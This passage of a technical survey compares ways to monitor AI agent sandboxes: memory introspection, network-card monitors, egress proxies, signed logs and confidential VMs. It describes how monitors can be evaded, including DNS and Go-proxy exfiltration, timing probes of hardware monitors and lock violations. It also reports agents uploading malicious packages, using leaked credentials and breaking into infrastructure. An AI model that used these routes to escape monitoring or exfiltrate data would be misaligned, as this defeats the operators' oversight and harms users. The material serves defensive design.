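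Periodic reading can also produce inconsistent results. If the guest deletes a process while the monitor is walking the process list, the monitor may follow a pointer into memory that the guest has already reused. Monitors built on LibVMI, the C library behind most VMI systems, typically pause the whole virtual machine so that nothing changes during a reading, though the kernel may be halfway through an update when the pause begins. Some systems avoid this by taking snapshots only when no processor is executing kernel code.

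A pause stops every program in the guest, including those unrelated to the process list. LibVMI adds to the delay by sending each request over a socket to an extension of KVM, which copies the data back. It can cache earlier answers, but these are of little use for checking what is running now. According to Teguia and colleagues, pauses also make the guest's clock drift from real time, and malware can detect the drift and hide. An agent with access to any outside clock could detect it too.

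### GoodKit

GoodKit, which Teguia and colleagues presented at the OSDI systems conference in July 2026, reads memory without pausing the target. The monitor, called the observer, runs in its own virtual machine under the same VMM process as the target. In the prototype, that process is a modified Firecracker, which maps selected parts of the target's memory into the observer. An observer with 2 GB of its own memory and a 10 GB target appears to have 12 GB of RAM, and it can read the target's share at normal speed. KVM needs no changes because it treats the observer as an ordinary virtual machine.

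To read consistent data, GoodKit uses Linux's existing locks. A kernel thread takes a lock before it changes the process list, so that no other thread can change the list at the same time. The observer takes the same lock, identifying itself as the target's idle task. Threads that need to change the list have to wait, but the rest of the guest keeps running. Taking and releasing a lock this way was 17 times faster than pausing and resuming the guest with LibVMI.

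The main test ran 14 benchmark programs, including a database, a web server and several compilations, while an observer read the credentials of the guest's processes. GoodKit slowed the programs by a factor of at most 1.06, compared with 5.15 to 37.6 for LibVMI. LibVMI's slowdown increases roughly in line with how often it reads, so an operator that read memory only every few seconds would see a much smaller difference between the two tools. With four GoodKit observers running at once, the average slowdown was a factor of 1.16. The paper calls this comparable to the result for a single observer, though it is well above the single observer's maximum.

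A second experiment tested whether the tools were fast enough to catch a rootkit that kept altering the credentials of chosen processes and quickly restoring them. At 200 alterations a second, LibVMI caught 0.16% of the alterations and GoodKit caught 99%.

The paper counts 21 use cases and itemises 16. Many are small checks, such as listing open files or looking for a keylogger. The larger ones include detectors for four publicly available Linux rootkits, and GoodKit found all four. Another detects ransomware using only the type, position and size of disk requests. Its F1 score was 0.76, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

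GoodKit's threat model assumes that the hypervisor and the VMM can be trusted and that the target may be fully compromised. The customer trusts the observer, but the cloud provider doesn't have to, because a malicious observer can do no more to other customers than any other virtual machine could. It can do a lot of harm to its own target, because it needs write access to at least the target's locks. An observer that crashes while holding a lock can block part of the guest, and GoodKit can't yet recover from this automatically. In one test, the target froze when more than one observer searched its thread list continuously, because it could never get the lock to update the list. Having one shared observer read on behalf of the others fixed this. The target then created about 35,000 threads a second, compared with 40,000 with no observers.

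Cooperating with the guest's locks is an odd choice when the guest may be fully compromised, because a hostile kernel could change the list without taking the lock, or take the lock and never release it. Teguia and colleagues concede that a cleverly compromised guest might evade an observer by violating the observer's assumptions about the kernel. GoodKit greatly reduces the overhead of introspection, but it does not protect against falsified records.

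The prototype has several limitations that would matter to anyone running many short-lived agent sandboxes. Starting an observer alongside the target lengthened the target's boot time by 8% to 11%. Starting it just afterwards added only 2% to 4%, but leaves the target's first moments unobserved. The observer and the target must run the same kernel image. The prototype also can't yet synchronise with data that Linux protects by read-copy-update, a method that works without ordinary locks and is common in recent kernels.

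GoodKit can also limit which regions of memory each observer may read. A configuration file lists the regions, and Firecracker enforces the list even if an observer is compromised. Without a list, an observer can read everything.

### Monitoring from a processor on the network card

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. It can read the server's memory by direct memory access, without using the server's processor. So a monitor on the card can keep running after an attacker has taken over the host, whereas a monitor in the hypervisor is not guaranteed to.

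People were doing this with simpler cards long before DPUs. Jain and colleagues describe Copilot, which used an add-in card to copy a machine's memory to a second computer, which then checked that the kernel's code and system call table hadn't changed. They also describe two weaknesses. The card can't read the cr3 register, and without it a monitor can't reliably reconstruct virtual memory. The host also has hardware that controls which parts of memory each device may reach, so a compromised host might be able to block the card's access.

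The best public measurements for a DPU come from *BlueGuard* (2025), by Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA. Their system ran on an NVIDIA BlueField-2 card, detected changes 4.3 times faster than earlier work and monitored tens of virtual machines at once without slowing the host. It can also inspect the hypervisor, and physical servers that don't have one. Teguia and colleagues, who have a rival design, object that the processor may change memory while the card is reading it, and that many data centres don't have the hardware.

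NVIDIA's DOCA Argus monitors a whole machine by reading its memory. An older NVIDIA tool, described in the *DOCA App Shield Agent Application Guide*, hashed the read-only memory of one chosen process at regular intervals to detect tampering. According to NVIDIA, Argus identifies the host's Linux version, applies a memory map for that version and fetches only the pieces of memory it needs. It decodes them into processes, threads and files, according to NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.0.0*, and exports the resulting events to the operator's security systems. It can also compare the hash of each running program with a list of what should be in its container.

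In September 2026 NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which has two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes and enforces policies on them. NVIDIA Sentry, which is unrelated to gVisor's kernel of the same name, is a watchdog on the newer BlueField-4 card. NVIDIA (2026) describes a reference design in which the card sits on the server's only path to the model, so Sentry could cut an agent off from it even if the host were compromised. In a later post, NVIDIA (2026) says Argus supplies Sentry with context from the memory of the agent's container or microVM. OpenShell can run on other companies' processors, but Sentry needs supported hardware (Help Net Security, *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, 2026).

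NVIDIA's claims for these products go well beyond the published measurements:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| BlueGuard detects changes 4.3 times faster than earlier work | Measured on a BlueField-2 card, in a peer-reviewed paper |
| BlueGuard monitors tens of virtual machines without slowing the host | Measured in the same paper |
| DOCA's threat detection is up to 1,000 times faster than agentless software | Advertised, without a description of the test |
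| Argus has zero overhead | Advertised |
| Sentry quarantines an agent within milliseconds | Advertised |
| Sentry is invisible to agents | Advertised |

The last claim is doubtful in principle. Jain and colleagues warn that software can probe even hardware monitors by writing to addresses that a monitor is likely to watch and timing how this affects other operations. A quarantine that takes milliseconds helps only after the difficult step of deciding that the agent has done something unacceptable.

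Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, told reporters that the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if AI companies had been using it for model evaluations, according to ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*. This is plausible because a card that controls a server's traffic doesn't depend on the software that the models got around. But the claim comes from the vendor, and nobody has tested it by replaying the incident against the product.

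NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* says that Argus doesn't violate privacy because it takes information only from kernel structures. Those structures include the names of open files and the addresses of network connections, which can be revealing. NVIDIA also lists command-line arguments among the things Argus analyses, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim because Linux keeps a program's arguments in the program's own memory. People sometimes put passwords and access tokens in those arguments.

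### Who has this access in a public cloud

Major cloud providers use VMI widely, according to Orenbach and colleagues, but their customers usually get no interface for it. LibVMI needs a modified hypervisor, and providers have good reason to keep customers away from the hypervisor because it isolates them from each other. KVMIveggur, a research system from 2022, was an attempt to give customers self-service introspection of their own machines on KVM. GoodKit has a similar aim and changes only the VMM, an unprivileged process that serves a single customer's machine. A customer would need the provider's agreement to control either the VMM or the hypervisor, but Teguia and colleagues argue that a provider could hand over the VMM more easily.

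An AI company that rents ordinary virtual machines and runs agents directly in them therefore can't read those machines' memory from outside, but its cloud provider can. If the company instead rents whole physical servers, or virtual machines that allow other virtual machines inside them, it can run its own hypervisor with each sandbox as a guest and read the sandboxes' memory from there. A DPU in a rented server would normally remain under the provider's control. Confidential VMs prevent even the provider from reading their memory from outside, so the research system 00SEVen places its introspection code inside the protected machine.

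### What memory can and can't reveal about an agent

GoodKit's experiments used benchmark programs, rootkits and ransomware, but no AI agents. BlueGuard's main results measure speed and scale. NVIDIA sells Sentry specifically for agents but announced it without a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for them. The published evidence therefore doesn't show how well any of these tools would work on a coding agent's sandbox. GoodKit's thread-creation test probably gives the closest estimate of the slowdown, since coding agents also start many short-lived processes. The target lost about an eighth of its speed in that test.

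Findings about detection are likely to apply less well to agent sandboxes than findings about overhead. A rootkit detector looks for conditions that are wrong on any machine, such as a system call that leads to code outside the kernel. Argus looks for departures from a baseline, assuming that containers from the same image should behave alike. NVIDIA gives the start of a bash shell as an example of an anomaly Argus can detect. That is a good alarm on a server that only answers web requests, but a coding agent routinely starts bash, and its job includes writing and running programs that weren't in the image. An operator would have to loosen the baseline so much that most of an agent's possible misbehaviour would count as normal.

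Memory reading seems well suited to protecting another recorder. An observer outside the virtual machine could check every few seconds that an eBPF recorder in the guest kernel is still in place and that nobody has changed the kernel's code. This requires reading only a few small regions of memory, which limits how much of the user's data the observer can read. These checks also have definite answers, unlike judging whether a shell command was suspicious. An attacker could still feed false data to an intact recorder, or remove it and put it back between two checks.

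Like other outside records, a process list doesn't show the purpose of an activity. One taken while Claude Mythos 5 was uploading its malicious package to PyPI would have looked much like one taken while any developer was publishing their work. But the guest's memory can hold more than a process list. If the agent software runs inside the guest, memory may well also contain the user's instructions, as plain text in the conversation that the software sends to the model. A monitor could find them there, but it would then be reading everything the user had typed and every file the agent had shown to the model.

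## Logging what crosses the network and storage boundary

An operator can detect data leaving a sandbox without reading the guest's memory. A program that hides from the process list or finishes between two scans still has to send data out of the sandbox to upload a file or break into another company's server. If all traffic has to leave through one place, the operator can record it there, whether it came from curl, a Python script or a compromised guest kernel.

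The difficulty is making sure that the sandbox has no way out except the ones being logged. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through the Domain Name System (DNS), which the network filter didn't cover. DNS turns host names into numeric addresses, and the server that answers for a domain can receive the full name that a program looked up. An agent can therefore send data out in the name it looks up and receive a reply in the answer.

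Tracekit Box, an open-source sandbox from Cygnux Labs, avoids this by giving each job a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The guest can communicate only through vsock, a direct socket between a virtual machine and its host, and it can't make DNS queries.

### One upload through a forced proxy

Suppose that an agent in this sandbox runs the earlier curl command and uploads notes.txt to files.example.com.

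1. curl has no route to the internet, so it asks a proxy on the host to connect it to files.example.com on port 443.
2. The proxy looks for the name on the operator's list of permitted hosts. If the name isn't there, Tracekit Box holds the request for up to two minutes while it waits for a person to approve it. It doesn't look up the name before then, because the lookup could itself carry data out.
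3. The proxy finds the numeric address and refuses to connect if the address is private or belongs to the cloud's metadata service, which can give programs the machine's own credentials. Otherwise it connects to the address it has just checked, since a second lookup might return a different one.
4. curl begins the encrypted connection with a message called the ClientHello, which normally contains the server's name in readable form. The proxy checks that this name matches the one in step 1. Otherwise curl could get permission for one site and then ask a shared server for another.
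5. The proxy passes the encrypted bytes between curl and the server.

To read the contents, the proxy has to change the last step. The proxy sets up two separate encrypted connections, as Google Cloud's *TLS inspection overview* explains. It makes its own certificate for files.example.com and gives it to curl, which accepts the certificate because the operator has configured the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate authority. The proxy then decrypts the upload, reads it, and encrypts it again for the real server.

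### Three depths of view

| What the operator records | How the upload appears | What the record misses | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses, timing and volume | 2 MB sent to a numeric address at 10:42 | Which site received it, if several share the address | Nothing |
| Host names from DNS and the ClientHello | 2 MB sent to files.example.com | The page, the account and the contents | Programs that encrypt the ClientHello, if the proxy refuses them |
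| Decrypted content | The text of notes.txt, the full web address and any access token | Data the agent encrypted itself, and protocols the proxy can't read | Programs that accept only a certificate they already know |

Upload volume is less informative for agents than for most software. An agent running in the sandbox sends its model the conversation so far, often including whole source files, so large uploads to the model's host are routine. An agent could also send stolen data slowly enough to stay under any volume threshold.

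Host names are enough to enforce a list of permitted sites, but not to detect misuse of a permitted site. The Go programming language has a public module proxy that fetches code from whatever host a module's name specifies. Ghosh warns that an agent with access to it can request a module whose name contains both the user's data and a domain the agent chooses, and Go's proxy would then send the data to that domain. The sandbox's own proxy would record an ordinary connection to proxy.golang.org.

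How much a host name reveals also depends on how the service assigns its host names. PyPI takes uploads at upload.pypi.org, which isn't among the hosts Tracekit Box permits for installing packages, so a log of host names would distinguish Claude Mythos 5's malicious upload from a download. GitHub uses api.github.com for both reading and writing in every repository, so the log wouldn't show whether an agent read or wrote, or which repository it used.

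Decryption can separate those cases. NVIDIA says its OpenShell can allow a read and block a write through the same API. But an agent could still put a user's passwords in an encrypted attachment and post it to a repository it has permission to change, and the operator would not know what was in the attachment even with the complete request.

Decryption also has practical limits. One version of NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware* lists traffic that OpenShell's content checks can't inspect, including binary WebSocket messages, compressed response bodies and raw TCP connections. Tracekit Box refuses encrypted ClientHellos, which may break Chromium-based tools, and it supports only the older HTTP/1.1 protocol on connections it decrypts. Probes on an encryption library don't need a substitute certificate, but they work only with libraries they recognise.

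An operator can limit the exposure by decrypting only some connections. nono, another sandbox, decrypts only the routes that need detailed rules or credentials. By default, Tracekit Box decrypts only connections to hosts for which it holds a secret. It also creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, valid only for those hosts, so a stolen signing key couldn't be used to impersonate any other site.

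### How OpenShell divides the work

OpenShell has three main parts that handle an agent's requests. Users create agents and supply policies and credentials through the gateway, the central service. For each agent, the gateway starts a supervisor that controls what may leave the sandbox. The sandbox contains the agent and a broker, a small process without special privileges that starts the agent and passes its network requests to the supervisor.

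When curl tries to connect, the broker catches the call using seccomp, a Linux facility for restricting or intercepting system calls. As Abdollahi and colleagues describe, the broker forwards the request to the supervisor, which checks it against the policy, opens the real connection from its own side and relays the bytes. A fourth component, the compute driver, sets up the sandbox and the supervisor separately, for example in two containers, and blocks every network path from the sandbox except the one to its supervisor. An agent that took over the broker could send the supervisor any request, but the supervisor would still apply the network policy.

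This separation is recent. In the May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor ran inside every sandbox, launched the agent as a restricted child process and sent its logs to the gateway. An agent that broke out of those restrictions could have reached the components that enforced the policy and recorded violations. By October, NVIDIA (2026) described the supervisor as completely separate from the sandbox. The degree of separation depends on the deployment, because two containers on one machine still share the host kernel.

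The supervisor can pass a permitted web request to programs called middleware, which inspect its contents. According to NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware*, the supervisor first checks the network policy, then runs the middleware, adds credentials and forwards the request. If middleware changes the body of a request in a protocol such as GraphQL, the supervisor checks the new body against the policy before continuing, because the change could turn a permitted operation into a forbidden one.

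By default, a failed content check blocks the request. An operator can choose to let such requests through, and OpenShell then logs that it skipped the check. An audit setting logs violations of the network policy without blocking them, which is useful for trying out a new policy. The built-in content filter is only an example. It looks for tokens beginning with "sk-" and doesn't recognise passwords in a JSON document. An operator who wants to detect leaked source code has to supply their own checker.

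OpenShell logs each checker's decision but discards any free-text explanation the checker gives, which could quote the user's request. An operator can therefore count blocked requests without collecting their contents, but someone investigating a blocked request may need the discarded text.

The policy itself also has to be correct, so OpenShell includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check that a proposed policy's permissions stay within a limit set by the organisation. NVIDIA tested this with agents that tried to obtain write access to a protected GitHub repository, over ten 30-minute sessions and two lasting two hours. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect,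 and no writes occurred. The result is encouraging for this second check on policy changes, but the vendor ran the test, it involved only one protected resource, and it doesn't show how often the supervisor would detect misuse of access that a policy allows.

### Credentials the agent never holds

A proxy that decrypts requests can also add credentials to them. According to NVIDIA's *Manage Providers*, the agent's environment in OpenShell contains a meaningless placeholder instead of each real credential. The agent puts the placeholder in its request, and the proxy replaces it with the real credential before forwarding the request. Most software needs no changes because it treats the placeholder as an ordinary token.

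Even with a placeholder, a carelessly designed proxy could send the real credential wherever the agent asked. Tracekit Box therefore ties each secret to exact host names and one header, the labelled part of a web request that normally carries an access token. A GitHub token, for example, might be valid only in the Authorization header of requests to api.github.com. If the agent puts the placeholder in another header, or sends it to another host whose traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. The placeholder can still leave over a connection that the proxy doesn't decrypt, but it is useless to whoever receives it.

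Responses can leak credentials too. A server might repeat the request's headers in an error message, which would give the agent the real token. Tracekit Box searches responses from those hosts for the secret and several encoded forms of it, and replaces any match with other text of the same length.

This arrangement makes the proxy more valuable to an attacker. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* warns that the protection fails if someone steals the proxy's signing key or redirects the sandbox's traffic to their own proxy. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* says that in NemoClaw, its tool built on OpenShell, the gateway is the only system of record for the real credentials, so one compromised gateway could expose the credentials of many users.

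Credential injection prevents theft better than it prevents misuse. The agent can't copy a GitHub token for later use, but it can send the proxy a request to delete a repository if both the token and the policy permit that. The operator still gets a record of each use. The leaked credentials that Claude Mythos 5 used to reach a security vendor's database were real and worked outside the machine they came from, which leaked placeholders would not have done.

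### What changed on disk

The network record of the curl upload doesn't show which file the data came from unless the proxy decrypts the connection. An operator can get some of this information from storage, by comparing the disk before and after a task or by serving the files from outside the guest.

Tracekit Box can find the agent's changes without rereading the whole project. It gives the agent a read-only disk containing the user's project and places an empty, writable disk on top, which stores every change. When the sandbox stops, a program in the guest compiles the changes into a patch, and software on the host checks the patch and applies it file by file. Changes to some files, such as those that control automatic builds, need explicit consent.

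A program inside the guest produces this patch, so a compromised guest could leave changes out of it. Omissions pose little risk to the user's repository, because omitted changes are never applied. They matter more in an investigation, where the operator would want to examine the upper disk directly. This is safer in a separate virtual machine than on the host, because a hostile disk image can exploit bugs in the software that reads it.

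Comparing snapshots also misses actions that leave no lasting change. curl only read notes.txt, so the disk would be the same before and after the upload. A file that the agent created and deleted between snapshots may leave traces in unused disk space, but it won't appear in a file comparison. When the agent writes outside the project folder, Tracekit Box keeps the data in memory, and it disappears when the sandbox stops.

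Serving the file system from outside fills some of these gaps. With virtio-fs, the guest kernel sends file operations to a server outside the guest. When a program opens notes.txt, the server receives the file's name and can log or refuse the request. The server's record of files and the proxy's record of connections give the operator of a microVM two of the five records that eBPF provides for a container, without a recorder in the guest. The server can't verify which program made the request, because that information would have to come from the guest's kernel.

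The guest kernel also caches recently used data, so a second read of the same file may never reach the server, and several small writes may arrive together later. Recording every read and write would produce an enormous log anyway. Airlock's file server, for example, records each creation, renaming and deletion but summarises the reads and writes for each open file.

### Following a sandbox's lifecycle

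The Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project tracks sandboxes from outside without reading their memory. According to Superuser, it sends its records through OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for collecting data about running software. An OpenTelemetry trace is a set of timed records that share an identifier. It might connect a user's request to the creation of a sandbox, its start, and its deletion 40 minutes later.

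A lifecycle record can help the operator find missing evidence, although it can't show that an agent uploaded notes.txt. If the records list 10,000 sandboxes and the proxy has logs for only 9,200, the other 800 either made no connections or had another route to the internet. A complete list of runs, with the network settings of each, would also have helped Anthropic notice the runs its first scan left out.

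NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* recommends sending records of lifecycle events and of permitted and refused connections to a central store. Many operators could start with these records, since collecting them requires neither decryption nor software in the guest.

### Keeping records that nobody can quietly change

Sending each record to another machine immediately protects it from an intruder who breaks in later, but a short gap remains between an action and when its record arrives. Airlock closes this gap for new HTTPS connections by opening each one only after an outside ledger has its record.

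Someone who controls the second machine could still edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it. To see how this works, take a log that contains only the number of kilobytes sent in three connections, and use a toy hash function:

new hash = the last three digits of (31 × previous hash + kilobytes sent)

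The chain starts from 0. An intruder later changes the second entry from 950 to 50 to hide a large upload.

| Entry | Original log | Original hash | Altered log | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 31 × 0 + 200 = 200, giving 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 950 | 31 × 200 + 950 = 7,150, giving 150 | 50 | 31 × 200 + 50 = 6,250, giving 250 |
| 3 | 120 | 31 × 150 + 120 = 4,770, giving 770 | 120 | 31 × 250 + 120 = 7,870, giving 870 |

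If the intruder changes only the entry, its stored hash of 150 no longer matches the recomputed value of 250. The intruder can make the log consistent again by replacing the hashes of entries 2 and 3, but the last hash is then 870, so anyone who saved the original 770 elsewhere can tell that something changed. Without that saved copy, the chain doesn't protect against an intruder who can rewrite all of it or who deletes the most recent entries.

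The toy function is also too weak, because changing 950 to 1,950 would produce the same hash, 150. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same hash.

To check one entry in a long chain, an auditor has to recompute the hashes from that entry up to the last one they trust. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. It hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one value, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. The log behind Ghosh's demonstration had 5,978 entries, so a proof needs at most 13 hashes. The proof also lets a user check one entry without receiving other users' records.

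If a log entry contains only a common file name, anyone with its plain hash can recover the name by hashing likely names until one matches. When Tracekit Box exports its records, it replaces the content of some with a salted, keyed hash, which prevents anyone without the key from guessing the content this way.

An operator that controls the whole log could still keep two versions and show a different one to each auditor. A witness run by someone else makes this harder. It signs the current root after checking that the new log only adds to the one it signed before. If the operator later rewrites an old entry, the new root conflicts with one the witness has already signed.

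### What Tracekit Box signs and how Ghosh tested it

Tracekit Box combines most of these methods. A separate process on the host, the signer, decides whether to allow each command started from the host, each outgoing connection and each file change returned to the user's project. It signs each decision before the action happens. It also signs records of events such as the use of a secret or a blocked attempt to leak one. The signed records form a hash chain, and the signer adds them to a Merkle tree.

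If the signer stops responding, Tracekit Box refuses further commands and connections. If it can't save a record it classifies as essential, it stops the sandbox and logs the gap. This avoids the silent loss of records when an eBPF buffer fills up, but it means a fault in the signer can stop everyone's work.

Ghosh ran 13 scripted tests on a real virtual machine, and all passed in a total of 28.5 seconds. In one, the proxy inserted a secret in the correct header, and in another it blocked the same secret's placeholder in a different header. Ghosh also fuzzed 15 parts of the system, feeding them large numbers of malformed inputs, and found nine faults, all since fixed. In the most serious, a malformed request could make the proxy send a real credential to the wrong site while the signed record named the correct site.

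A published demonstration contains 102 signed records from a session in which a person typed seven commands. The commands made 39 connection attempts. The signer's default rules flagged all 39, including those for an ordinary package installation, so the flags would not help in choosing which connections to investigate.

These tests show that the main paths work, but Ghosh has not yet put a capable agent in the sandbox and told it to escape. There are no measurements of how much the proxy and signer slow an agent down. The first version also runs Firecracker without its jailer, an extra layer of confinement for the VMM process.

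A valid signature proves that nobody changed a record after it was signed, but not that the record was true or that the action was harmless. If an agent runs a script that starts a hundred other programs, the signed log contains only the command that started the script and whatever those programs sent through the proxy.

The signer for the published records ran on the same host and under the same user account as the sandbox's management software, so any other process with that account's access could have signed false records. No outside witness had signed the records, and they can't be used to prove that a real Tracekit Box sandbox produced them. Running the signer under its own account would keep out ordinary processes, and a witness on another machine would expose later rewriting. Someone who gained root access to the host could still sign false records of later events.

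## Monitoring encrypted virtual machines that the host cannot read

Someone with root access to an ordinary host can read every guest's memory and sign false log entries. Confidential VMs prevent the host from reading their memory, so an operator that moves its sandboxes into them also loses memory introspection.

### How the processor keeps the host out

AMD's version is called SEV-SNP. A small separate processor on the chip creates a different encryption key for each virtual machine and never reveals it to the hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the memory controller encrypts the guest's data on its way to RAM and decrypts it on the way back. The processor also encrypts the guest's registers whenever the hypervisor takes over. A monitor on the host therefore can't begin the walk through the process list, because it can't read cr3 or the guest's page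 tables.

Encryption alone wouldn't stop the host from tampering. The host decides which page of physical RAM holds each page of the guest's memory, so it could swap in an old copy without decrypting anything. SEV-SNP prevents this with the reverse map table, which records the owner of each page of RAM and the guest address it must map to.

Suppose the guest's page 9 is stored in page 700 of the machine's RAM. The entry for page 700 names the guest, gives the number 9 and shows that the guest has accepted the page. A malicious host now assigns page 800 to the guest as its page 9 and redirects the guest there. The hardware marks every newly assigned page as not yet accepted, and only the guest can accept it, so the guest's next read of page 9 causes a fault. The guest had already accepted page 9, so the host must have swapped it, and the guest should shut down.

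Intel TDX adds software called the TDX module, which runs in a processor mode that shields it from the hypervisor. The module loads a private key for each virtual machine, and only the module and the machine itself can access that machine's memory, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) gives a similar role to firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM). On every memory access, Arm's hardware checks whether the requester may use the page and blocks the host from pages that belong to a protected machine.

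Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offer both SEV-SNP and TDX, and Amazon offers SEV-SNP, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026). As of November 2026, no commercial processor supported Arm CCA.

### What the operator can still observe

If an agent runs the curl upload in a confidential VM, the operator can't see that curl is running or that notes.txt is open. A gateway outside the machine can still record that 2 MB went to files.example.com at 10:42.

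| Source of information | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, read from the hypervisor | Raw bytes | Encrypted data, or nothing on newer processors |
| Memory, read from a network card | Raw bytes | Blocked, unless the guest admits the card |
| Virtual disk | Readable blocks, unless the guest encrypts them | Normally encrypted blocks |
| Network metadata | Addresses, timing, volume and often host names | The same |
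| Contents of encrypted connections | Readable if the guest trusts the proxy's certificate | The same, but the host can't secretly add the certificate |
| Resource use | Processor time, memory and disk traffic | The same |
| Starting, pausing and stopping | Full control | Full control |

The operator keeps most of its power to contain an agent, because it can cut the network connection or stop the machine without knowing what is happening inside. Investigating afterwards is harder because a snapshot of the machine's memory contains only encrypted data.

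Some information also leaks to the hypervisor, which can detect when the guest hands over control, receives a code for the reason, and can time the guest's operations. On older AMD processors, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, and researchers have used this to infer what a guest was doing. An operator could hardly run a monitoring service on these leaks, and newer processors can also hide the encrypted data.

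### What attestation proves

A customer can't tell from outside whether a provider has really started a confidential VM or what software is in it. Attestation supplies evidence in the form of a report signed by the hardware. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. When the machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents. The resulting hash is called the measurement.
2. The user's software sends the machine a random number.
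3. The machine creates an encryption key pair and requests a report. It supplies a hash of the random number and its public key for the report to include.
4. The hardware signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to the manufacturer.
5. The user's software checks the signature, the random number and the measurement. Only then does it encrypt the user's data for that public key.

The random number shows that the report is fresh. Including the public key stops a dishonest host from forwarding a genuine report from one machine while collecting the data on another.

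The user has to check the right values. In TDX, the fixed launch measurement covers the firmware, according to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026). Four other registers can record software that loads later. Each works as a hash chain, so later software can add to the record but can't erase it.

Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the machine starts with a backdoor, the report will accurately identify the software that contains it. If an agent takes over the kernel an hour later, the launch measurement will not change.

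The user must also trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the hardware. The TEE.Fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM attacks have broken the protection of current designs by interfering with the hardware. In a public cloud, the company that houses the server usually also runs the hypervisor, so a customer who distrusts the provider's software still has to trust its data centre. Firmware bugs are another risk. On the first processors with SEV-SNP, researchers extracted the secret used to derive the signing keys. Asad and colleagues say this made it possible to forge reports.

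### Putting the monitor inside the protected machine

*00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) gives its monitor more privilege than the guest kernel, so an agent that controls the kernel can't disable the monitor. SEV-SNP can divide one virtual machine into four privilege levels. The monitor runs at level 0 and can read all of the machine's memory. The operating system runs at level 1, and the processor blocks it from accessing the monitor's pages.

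The machine's owner uses an encrypted connection to ask the monitor to read particular pages or registers. The host forwards the messages but can't read them. The attestation report includes the privilege level of the software that requested it, so malware at level 1 can't pose as the monitor.

To get a consistent scan, the monitor sends the host a request to pause level 1. The monitor then changes a setting in the saved registers so that the processor can't resume level 1 until the monitor changes it back. The host can delay the scan by ignoring the request, but it can't run the guest's operating system once the scan has begun.

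Schwarz and Rossow timed ten checks, such as listing processes and open files, from another server on the same network. The checks took a median of 69 to 204 milliseconds, on average 20% longer than ordinary introspection from the host on an unprotected machine. A 204-millisecond pause every five seconds would take up about 4% of the guest's time. The monitor uses no processor time between scans.

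Traps are much slower. Each trapped write took about 0.75 milliseconds even with the owner's software on the same server, compared with 0.013 milliseconds for ordinary introspection. A build that triggered 10,000 traps would take over seven seconds longer. Traps are therefore practical for guarding a few critical pages, such as the system call table, but not for recording everything an agent does.

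00SEVen found all four rootkits in its tests. Another experiment is probably more relevant to agents. A cloud provider can see that a confidential VM has connected to a suspicious address, but not which program made the connection. The provider can alert the customer, who then uses 00SEVen to search each process's open connections for that address. The search took 122 milliseconds.

Schwarz and Rossow assume that the host isn't helping the attacker inside the guest. A colluding host could delay the monitor and warn the attacker to remove any traces before the pause took effect. This assumption is less safe for AI agents than it used to be, because the models in the Hugging Face incident also broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. An agent that reached the host could help another that was still in a guest.

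*Secure Monitoring of Confidential VMs with Isolated Agents* (Nono and Kourai, 2025) describes SEVmonitor, a system that uses software isolation instead of privilege levels. SEVmonitor confines the monitored programs to a container or an inner virtual machine within the confidential VM. A small memory reader stays outside that container or inner VM, in the guest kernel or in a second hypervisor inside the guest. It encrypts the pages it reads and sends them to detection software in another confidential VM belonging to the same customer.

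A host can keep 00SEVen's monitor from running by never switching to level 0. SEVmonitor's reader is harder to stop because it runs as part of the guest's normal work. The host would have to stop the whole virtual machine, and the customer would notice.

With the agent in a container, network throughput fell by only 3.8%, but an agent that escaped to the guest kernel could disable the reader. An inner virtual machine isolates the agent better but reduces throughput more. Network throughput fell by 8.9% with BitVisor, a hypervisor built to run a single guest, and by 11% with Xen, a general-purpose one. Web server throughput fell by 15% with BitVisor and 19% with Xen.

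The real overhead could be higher. In the tests with an inner virtual machine, Nono and Kourai did not turn on memory encryption for the monitored machine because they had not yet combined the two features. Their server's processor was also a generation too old for SEV-SNP. The stronger version of SEVmonitor has therefore not been tested on the kind of machine it is meant for.

### Putting it in the firmware

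Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *RealmEye* that Arm CCA has no equivalent of AMD's privilege levels. They put their monitor in the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), which already has access to the memory and registers of every protected machine. RealmEye needs no software in the guest. The RMM scans a machine just before letting it resume, encrypts the result for the machine's owner and gives it to the host to deliver.

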